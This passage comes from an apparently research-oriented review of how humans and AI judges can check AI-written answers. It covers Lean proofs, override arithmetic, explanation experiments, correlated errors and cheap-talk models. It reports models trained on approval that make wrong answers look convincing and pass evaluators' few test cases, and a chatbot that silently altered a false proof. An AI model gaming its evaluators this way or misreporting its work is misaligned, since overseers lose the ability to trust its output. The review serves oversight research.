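| OSVerify | 58.0% | 5.0 |
| OSVerify with extra training for the second step | 62.3% | 4.6 |

Under this assumption, only about 22% of the proofs that reach the expert are correct, even with the best filter. A pass means only that OSVerify did not confirm a serious error. When it rejects a proof, it identifies a specific alleged error that an expert can check.

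Averaged over three sets of problems, OSVerify cut the number of wrong proofs that experts would have to read by 46% compared with voting, and by 57% with the extra training. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues report the best threshold for the same proofs on which they measured performance, while a user would have to choose the threshold beforehand. The results also become unstable when the system may not reject any right proof. Under that rule, the system with GPT-5 mini rejected 34% of wrong First Proof attempts, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

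Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models in these tests to imitate a judge who faces problems beyond its ability. They also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claims to solve a central problem in its area. OSVerify found a mistake in every one, and human experts confirmed them all. The preprints' main conclusions held after revision. Nie and colleagues do not state which of OpenAI's releases the preprints came from. In a draft proof of a number theory conjecture, OSVerify also found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed.

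### What a Lean proof certifies

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs come with Lean versions and that more will follow. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with Lean versions at about a third of the results, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, gives about 42% of the main results. OpenAI may have added Lean versions between the two reports.

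A proof that Lean accepts establishes "the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used" (Lee 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Even if a proof contains thousands of steps that no person has read, the judge doesn't have to trust the model that wrote them.

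A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist and the statement is therefore true. Similarly, someone who accidentally gives a theorem contradictory assumptions can prove it, but the theorem applies to nothing. A judge also has to confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and does not use "sorry", a Lean keyword that lets an unfinished proof through. Bad translation is a real danger, and Quanta Magazine reports that a Meta project, which claimed in May 2026 to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, was full of errors.

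The work left for the person depends on the length of the statement, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no written paper. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several different checkers. The article concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That also assumes that the formal statement is faithful, so a person has to check the statement and the definitions behind it. This is a small task because the hypothesis takes one sentence: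 every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½.

A Lean proof also does not certify the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot based on GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a Lean proof that passed. Someone who saw only the false proof and the successful check might conclude that the false proof was correct.

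Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean bound is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen told reporters that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A judge who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean proof once she has checked the statement, but a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper can't, because Lean may have checked a different lemma.

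Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that a mathematician will struggle to compare one formal statement with one English sentence.

The manuscripts without Lean proofs have no such certificate, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according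 to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some of the unformalized proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

An AI-written proof can take more effort to check than to produce. The OpenAI results took, on average, computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Discussions of the generator–verifier gap usually assume the same person or machine both produces and checks the work. When a fast model writes proofs and a busy expert reads them, the gap can reverse, even though each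 would find checking easier than producing.

Lean proofs offer a solution to this problem because machines can now write them too. Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that he and his collaborators formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours. According to Quanta Magazine, a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. If formalization keeps getting easier, a judge could reasonably refuse to read a proof that comes without a formal version.

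### Where checking costs as much as producing

No one has anything like a Lean proof for a forecast or long-range advice. Suppose a city asks a model whether its water demand will double in 20 years, and the model answers yes with ten pages of analysis. The city's engineers can check the arithmetic and look up the population figures. Those checks can expose a bad analysis, but even a flawless one can reach the wrong answer, because demand depends on future droughts, prices and migration. To judge the forecast properly, the engineers would have to wait 20 years or make their own forecast, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

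A long enough track record could help the judge. Suppose she wants to distinguish a forecaster who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions from one who is right on 60%. She needs about 140 questions with known outcomes for a test that mistakes the worse forecaster for the better one at most 5% of the time and recognises the better one 80% of the time. She could collect these in a few months if the questions were about next week, but if they were about the next 20 years, the developer would have replaced the model long before the outcomes were known. She could test the model on short-range questions instead, but she would then have to assume that skill at those carries over to long-range ones.

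Even waiting for the outcome may not show whether advice was good. If the model recommends a new reservoir and the city builds it, the engineers eventually learn how the city fared with the reservoir, but not how it would have fared if it had spent the money on repairing pipes.

Some long-range forecasts have consequences that a judge can check sooner. For example, a forecast that demand will double in 20 years at a steady rate implies growth of about 3.5% a year. A fall in demand over the next two years would count against the forecast, but growth of 3.5% would fit many other forecasts just as well.

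## Complementarity: what the judge must contribute as the model improves

A judge who can check something about an answer still has to decide when to overrule the model. Complementarity means the judge and the model together decide better than either alone. This gets harder as the model improves, because most of the answers the judge could overrule are then right.

### When overriding helps

Take questions with two possible answers, and let p be the chance that the model is right. After reading the answer and any explanation, the judge flags some answers as wrong and switches them to the other option. Let w be the share of wrong answers she flags, and r the share of right answers she flags. Every flagged wrong answer becomes right and every flagged right answer becomes wrong, so

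new accuracy = p + (1 − p)·w − p·r

Overriding raises accuracy only if (1 − p)·w is greater than p·r, which rearranges to

w / r > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the model's odds of being correct. The rate at which the judge flags wrong answers, divided by the rate at which it flags correct ones, must exceed those odds.

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and the judge flags 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Her ratio is 12, but the bar is 95 / 5 = 19. In every 100 answers, she corrects 3 of the 5 wrong ones and spoils 4.75 of the 95 right ones, so accuracy falls to 93.25%. The same judge would help a weaker model:

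| Model's accuracy | Bar for the ratio | Accuracy after her overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 84.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 93.25% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.65% |

Her overrides stop helping once the model is right more than about 92% of the time. To help a model that is right 99% of the time, she would have to catch the same 60% of errors while flagging fewer than 1 in 165 right answers. Helping is harder when there are more than two options, because she also has to choose the right replacement, and w counts only the errors she corrects.

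On a two-option question, a judge who flags every answer that differs from her own replaces the model's answers with hers, so the pair is exactly as accurate as she is. A weaker judge therefore has to accept the model's answer in most disagreements. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own, the model is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 23 questions in every 100, and she is wrong on 19 of those. She can improve on the model only if she can identify the few disagreements where she is likely to be right.

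The bar can also be low for some of a model's answers even when its overall accuracy is high. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for a disease that 20 of them have, and correctly classifies 95% of the ill and 95% of the healthy. It gives positive results for 19 ill people and 49 healthy ones, so only 28% of its positives are correct, and the bar for overriding them is about 0.4. If the judge reviews only the positives, with the same flag rates as before, she clears 29 healthy people and 1 ill person, and accuracy rises from 95% to 97.8%. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines simple rules of this sort. Requiring both the person and the algorithm to report a positive can do well when positives are rare, because it cuts false alarms, while acting on a positive from either can do well when positives are common.

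### Rejecting or reviewing instead of reversing

Wrongly clearing one ill person may matter more than clearing 29 healthy ones, and accuracy ignores that difference. Costs matter even more when the judge rejects flagged answers instead of reversing them. Suppose accepting a right answer gains G, accepting a wrong one loses L, and rejecting an answer scores 0. Rejecting the flagged answers then helps if

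w / r > (p / (1 − p)) · (G / L)

If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, as in the earlier examples, the bar at 95% accuracy drops from 19 to 9.5. The judge with a ratio of 12 now clears it, and the average score rises from 0.85 to 0.8625 per answer. If a wrong answer loses 100 times what a right one gains, the bar is just below 1 even for a model that is right 99% of the time, so acting on any flags that are better than random raises the average score. A weak judge can therefore still help by blocking actions where mistakes are very harmful, long after the model has become too accurate for her corrections to improve its answers.

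She can also send flagged answers to a slower and better reviewer, such as a specialist. In the 95% example, she sends on 7.75 of every 100 answers, of which 3 are wrong. A specialist who never errs would raise accuracy to 98%. One who sometimes errs still helps if he is right about more than 61% of the flagged answers, since 61% of them were already right. With the 99% model, only about one flagged answer in nine is wrong, so he must be right about more than 89% of them to improve accuracy.

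### Fok and Weld's thesis

Being able to verify answers could give a judge a high enough ratio. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI system sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, accepts the right answers and solves the rest herself, which gives 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%. Blake, who is right half the time alone, reaches 55%. Neither ever flags a right answer, so r is zero, the ratio is infinite, and they would improve on any model that is less than perfectly accurate.

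Most explanations in the reviewed research do nothing like this. Suppose a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences praising the special effects. The highlights are plausible, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader finds that out only by reading to the end, which is the work the system was supposed to save. A system can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and the reader may then wrongly reject the answer.

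The judge also needs some knowledge to verify an answer. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research on groups, which found that a member with the right answer can persuade the rest only if the rest know enough to recognise a solution they couldn't have found. The table below adds the tasks to Fok and Weld's tally of 29 results.

| Could people check the answer from the explanation? | Results | Tasks | Did the pair beat both the person and the AI system? |
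|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, two sets of multiple-choice questions | Yes, in all 5 |
| No | 3 | Sentiment of reviews, logical reasoning, image classification | Yes, but also with only a recommendation and a confidence score |
| No | 21 | Mostly predictions from data, such as reoffending, income, fraud and house prices | No |

In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanation listed or highlighted the features that most influenced the system. These tasks also tend to have uncertain outcomes. For example, nobody can confirm from a defendant's file that he will reoffend. It is therefore hard to tell from the table whether a better explanation would have helped.

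### Early experiments

Two of the three doubtful cases come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which had Fok and Weld among its co-authors. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that earlier studies credited explanations with improving human decisions when the AI system alone would have done better still. In one study, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time unaided and 75% with the system's help, but the system alone scored 87%. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering LSAT questions.

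On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the system 84%. People who saw its recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, so the pair achieved complementarity. People who also saw the words that most influenced the system scored 88%. Across the tasks, explanations tended to make people accept the recommendation whether or not it was right. With the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, an explanation of the recommended answer raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most participants could spot the system's mistakes there without help.

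Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They tested this with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

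In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced these mistakes and raised accuracy. Writing out the same route as "left, up, right" worked no better than giving no explanation. People also accepted wrong exits less often when the bonus for each solved maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. When the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

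Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) seem at first to have found the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Their 200 participants read short biographies, each shown with an AI system's suggestion, and chose the person's profession from five options. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions on easy biographies, but this benefit shrank as the decisions got harder and disappeared for the hardest.

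"Hard" means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes a long time to solve but has one clear answer, and a marked route removes most of the work. A hard biography is one that people disagree about, because the text could describe either a professor or a psychologist, and highlighting a few words doesn't settle which. Both results fit Fok and Weld's thesis, but the evidence from the biographies is weak, because the interaction between explanations and difficulty was only just statistically significant for agreement with wrong suggestions and not significant for accuracy.

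All three early results come from small classifiers or simulations, none of which wrote its own explanations in prose. People also learned little about why the system was right, because a highlighted word explains much less than the argument a current language model gives.

### Experiments with language models' explanations

Explanations in fluent prose have had mixed effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual and mathematical questions, with answers that came from ChatGPT and Perplexity but were attributed to a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it had links to sources. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced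 reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this finding rests on very few texts.

People may like an explanation without using it to check anything. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, reports that participants found written explanations helpful, particularly when the AI system was right or highly confident. It also notes that few people in earlier experiments opened the sources they were given.

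The LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* is the strongest case for explanations in prose. It also tested explanations by experts and a display of the predicted probabilities. The override condition turns its results into a limit on how accurate the AI system can be before people's overrides make things worse:

| What participants saw | Departed from right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Ratio | Overrides help if the AI system's accuracy is below |
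|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 37.5% | 27.5% | 0.7 | 42% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 45.0% | 35.0% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Expert's explanation | 31.7% | 36.2% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Language model's explanation | 10.8% | 47.5% | 4.4 | 81% |

The language model's explanations improved the ratio sixfold, to 4.4, but that is far below the 19 needed when a model is 95% accurate. If people checked such a model's answers this well, they would do better to accept them all.

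*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual claims, AI agents' plans that might be unsafe, and statements by models that might be lying. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Without assistance, the committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, which is 12.7 points higher than Sonnet alone.

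Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about, leaving the rest to the person. Their figures imply the following rates, each measured against the model that gave the help:

| Committee | Corrected the model's errors | Wrong where the model was right | Ratio | Bar |
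|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, against Sonnet | 37% | 24% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| With three candidate answers from Sonnet | 21% | 16% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Alone, against Gemini | 36% | 22% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| With a question Gemini had divided | 22% | 11% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Both kinds of assistance cut the share of model errors that people corrected by about two fifths. The candidate answers also moved the committees further from the bar. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people seldom picked the right one. On the lie-detection items, those who chose a listed answer did so 11% of the time. Dividing the question halved people's own mistakes and lifted the committees just over the bar, to 64.5% against 63.4% for Gemini alone. This one-point gap is too small to rely on, especially as the two kinds of assistance used different models and the comparison between conditions was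 observational.

Even so, an overseer may prefer the unassisted committee. If she wants a second opinion to set beside the model's, she needs the corrections that people stop making when they have help. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 84.9% with divided questions and 81.2% with candidate answers. Help made them better at approving safe plans, but letting an unsafe plan through may do far more harm than holding up a safe one.

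Shi and colleagues also tried to combine human and model answers after the fact, for example by taking the human answer whenever the model's confidence was low. Across 260 configurations, even the combining rule that did best on the test items scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human or the model alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that combining human and AI judgments gained only 0.4 points over the AI system alone, partly because people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items.

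### Errors that the judge and the model share

A judge can correct an error only if she doesn't make it herself. Let h be the chance that she is right on her own, and φ the correlation between her mistakes and the model's, which is 0 if they are unrelated. The share of questions on which she is right and the model is wrong is

(1 − p)·h − φ·√(p(1 − p)·h(1 − h))

If a judge is right 80% of the time, a model is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the judge is right and the model wrong on 4% of questions. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, this falls to 0.5%, because the judge also gets wrong nearly every question the model gets wrong. Even someone who always knew which of the two to believe could then raise accuracy only to 95.5%.

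When the judge is another AI system, the correlation may be rising. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree in this sense on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities a model gives to each option. They then compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions, grouping models of similar accuracy and comparing only those from different developers. They found that more accurate models made more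 similar mistakes.

They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions). The pattern held for all nine judges, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. A judge that shares a model's misconceptions will tend to find explanations based on them convincing.

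Goel and colleagues also found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes at the start. They acknowledge that these correlations can't show that similarity causes the effects. The models they studied are also now old.

Models' errors still correlate more with each other than with people's errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A person will therefore usually catch more of a model's errors than an equally accurate second model would. But the assistance Shi and colleagues tested made people's errors more like the model's, so a persuasive explanation can reduce the difference that makes a human judge useful.

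It may be hard to get that difference back by instructing the model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of people and language models are positively correlated, strongly in one of its two data sources and modestly in the other. Prompting the model to reason differently from people, or to attend to different information, did not reliably change the correlation.

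Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical analysis of people who don't account for the overlap between their own information and the AI system's. When the overlap is low, assistance helps until the system is so strong that it does better alone. When the overlap is moderate, assistance also fails if the system is too weak, because the harm from people misusing its advice outweighs the benefit. As the overlap grows, assistance helps over a narrower range of system strengths, and above a certain overlap the pair never outperforms the better of the two alone.

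### Values, context and authority

Perhaps a judge doesn't need to improve the model's accuracy because she contributes something else, such as values. A patient may reasonably refuse an operation because she dreads the recovery, even if the model is right that it would probably lengthen her life. She hasn't overridden an error, so the condition doesn't apply to her. It is also up to the judge to decide the gains and losses that set the bar for rejecting an answer. But this is a reason for her to state what she wants, which she can often do once and in advance, and it gives her no special ability to check whether the operation would work. People also aren't always better than models at questions that sound like matters of value. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the models were often right and the people wrong on the bias and fairness items, which had reference answers.

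Context is a stronger candidate. Fok and Weld mention photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. A judge who overrides only for a specific reason like this flags few right answers. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and the judge has information the model lacks in 3% of cases, 80% of which the model gets wrong. If she overrides it only in those cases, her private knowledge raises accuracy from 95% to 96.8%. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) makes the same point about hiring, where how well recommendations work depends on how the person uses her private information to decide when to follow them.

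Her advantage lasts only as long as the model lacks the information. If she can tell the model about the snow, it can adjust the exposure itself. She keeps her advantage when she can't put what she knows into words, isn't allowed to share it, or doesn't realise it matters until she sees the answer. An explanation can help in that last case. If a model writes that it chose a drug because the patient has no allergies, a doctor who knows otherwise can see that the answer needs to change, even if she couldn't have chosen the drug herself.

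The judge's remaining contribution is authority. Bansal and colleagues point out that law or ethics may require a person to make the final decision and answer for it. Fok and Weld accept that when a person must decide and the AI system is more accurate, an explanation can be useful simply because it makes people more willing to follow the system's advice. This can bring the pair up to the system's accuracy. But a judge who approves every answer adds no information about any particular one, and Fok and Weld call it arguably naive to think of this as meaningful oversight.

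A person with authority can still withdraw a system that fails too often, or keep it away from decisions where a mistake would be disastrous, even if she cannot tell which of its current answers are wrong. In making these choices, a record of how the system's past answers turned out will usually help her more than its explanation of the current one.

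## Cheap talk: explanations the judge cannot check

An explanation that the judge cannot check can still inform her, as long as the model would have explained a wrong answer differently. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs the sender nothing, it commits the sender to nothing, and the receiver cannot verify it. A job applicant's claim that he works hard is cheap talk. The employer learns nothing from it because, as a 2025 economics lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare points out, every applicant would make the same claim.

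Unlike cheap talk, an action that takes effort can be informative. An employer can learn something from a degree, for example, if good workers find it easier to earn than bad ones do. Long written arguments may once have worked a little like this, because someone defending a wrong answer for ten pages had to spend days on it and might have noticed the mistake while writing. A language model can write ten fluent pages in a few minutes, as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

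### An adviser with a small bias

Cheap talk can convey information when the two sides want nearly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much it can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

Suppose an insurance company's AI system advises a customer on how much cover to buy. The right amount lies between £0 and £100,000, and she considers every amount in that range equally likely. The system knows the exact figure. She wants to buy the right amount, while the company wants her to buy £5,000 more than that, and she knows this about the company. Write t for the right amount as a fraction of £100,000, a for the amount she buys, and b for the bias, here 0.05. The payoffs are

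customer: −(a − t)²  company: −(a − t − b)²

The system can't simply report t, because if she believed its figures, the company would gain by having the system add £5,000 to each one. She would expect that and subtract £5,000, the system would then add more, and soon she could learn nothing from its exact figures.

Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains t. The customer then buys the midpoint of that interval. When t is at the boundary between two intervals, the company must be indifferent between their midpoints, because otherwise the system would misreport amounts near the boundary. The company's ideal purchase there, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one length L′, the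 midpoints are t − L/2 and t + L′/2, and halfway between them is t + (L′ − L)/4. So L′ = L + 4b, and each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

The lengths of N intervals must add up to 1, so the first has length

L₁ = (1 − 2N(N−1)b) / N

This is positive only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the system can send at most three different messages:

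| Message | Right amount is between | Customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Low | £0 and £13,333 | £6,667 |
| Medium | £13,333 and £46,667 | £30,000 |
| High | £46,667 and £100,000 | £73,333 |

If the right amount is exactly £13,333, the company would like her to buy £18,333, which is £11,667 away from both £6,667 and £30,000. The "high" message has to be vague, because if it covered a narrower range, the system would send it for customers who need less.

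As the bias grows, the messages disappear one at a time. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) reports that the fourth message disappears at a bias of 1/24, the third at 1/12 and the second at 1/4. The table below shows the messages that remain, and compares the customer's average squared error with that of a customer who gets no advice and buys £50,000 of cover.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Average squared error, compared with no advice |
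|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

These are the best cases, but there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the messages convey nothing. If the customer ignores the system's messages, the system has no reason to make them informative, and if they aren't informative, she is right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, but nothing in the model guarantees that they will reach it. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2024) that, for games with finitely many possible facts and actions, it is computationally hard in general even to decide whether any equilibrium is better for the receiver than babbling.

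### A model that gains from every acceptance

The insurance company at least wants customers who need more cover to buy more. Suppose instead that a developer trains a model by rewarding it whenever the judge accepts its answer. The reward is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model's incentive to get it accepted does not depend on the truth.

A sender who always prefers higher actions can convey nothing in equilibrium, as Barton (2022) notes in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*. If two messages led to different actions, the sender would always choose the one that led to the higher action. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) state more generally that a sender whose preferences do not depend on the facts must be indifferent among all the messages it sends.

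If the judge can only accept or reject, every explanation the model uses must give the same chance of acceptance. The explanations may still contain some information. For example, answers with one kind of explanation might be right 75% of the time and answers with another kind 68% of the time. But if she accepts any answer with more than a two-thirds chance of being right, she accepts both kinds, and she could have done so without reading the explanations.

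In the running example, right answers look convincing 80% of the time and wrong ones 30%, and reading the explanations raises the judge's average score from 0.10 to 0.38. If further training makes wrong answers look convincing 80% of the time too, a judge who knows this accepts everything, and the average score falls back to 0.10.

A judge who still assumes 30% accepts only the answers with convincing explanations, 56 right and 24 wrong out of every 100. She earns (56 − 2 × 24) / 100 = 0.08. She would do better to ignore the explanations, because 14 of the 20 answers she rejects for their poor explanations are right.

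A judge who trusts the explanations loses more on harder questions. If the model is right only half the time, a judge with no explanations should reject everything and earn 0. With the old explanations, she would have earned 0.10 per answer. Once wrong answers look as convincing as right ones, a judge who hasn't noticed the change accepts 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones out of every 100, and earns −0.40 per answer.

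### What training on approval has done

The model doesn't have to plan any of this, or even know which of its answers are wrong. Training reinforces whatever the model did before the judge accepted an answer. If a confident tone or a well-placed quotation gets a wrong answer accepted, the model will use it more, and the signs that used to reveal wrong answers will gradually disappear.

Wen and colleagues saw this happen in 2024, in the experiment described earlier with questions about a passage. In a second test with programming problems, evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs rose by about 18 percentage points. The evaluators could run the programs, but they had limited time and tried only a few simple test cases. The trained models produced programs that passed those cases and failed others. An explanation or answer that is checkable in principle can still work like cheap talk if the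 judge's checks are few and predictable.

Models have become much more capable since then. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Whether to donate has no right answer, so this doesn't tell us whether the systems are as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. But it suggests that a judge should not count on noticing when an AI system is merely persuasive.

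### Giving the judge the model's reasoning

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by showing the judge the reasoning that led to the answer, since the model did not write it to persuade her. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this with AI judges in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Four models, Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 500 questions from each of four sets: Natural Questions, which asks for single facts; HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts; GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems; and MATH-500, which contains harder competition problems. Up to ten models then judged each answer, once without seeing the reasoning and once with it. Another model decided which answers were right by comparing them with reference answers.

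The table shows results for Natural Questions, where 23.2% of the smallest Qwen3 model's answers were right. In each cell, the first figure is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with reasoning. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, and the last two columns convert these into shares of the wrong and right answers.

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
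|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.0% → 41.4% | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

All seven of the judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak became less accurate when they saw the reasoning. The share of Qwen3-8B's accepted answers that were right fell from 34% without the reasoning to 25% with it, barely above the 23% of all answers that were right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same figure rose from 49% to 69%, partly because Sonnet became much stricter, rejecting nearly half of the right answers. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%, higher than any judge in the table except Sonnet scored with the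 reasoning.

The judges that benefited were stronger than the model they were judging. When the answers came from DeepSeek-V3.1, all six judges did worse if they saw the reasoning. Of those answers, 46.4% were right. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12% to 63%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when its answer is wrong. The comparison between models is rough, because the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were right varies from 23% to 45% across their experiments, but each judge's drop is too large for this variation to explain.

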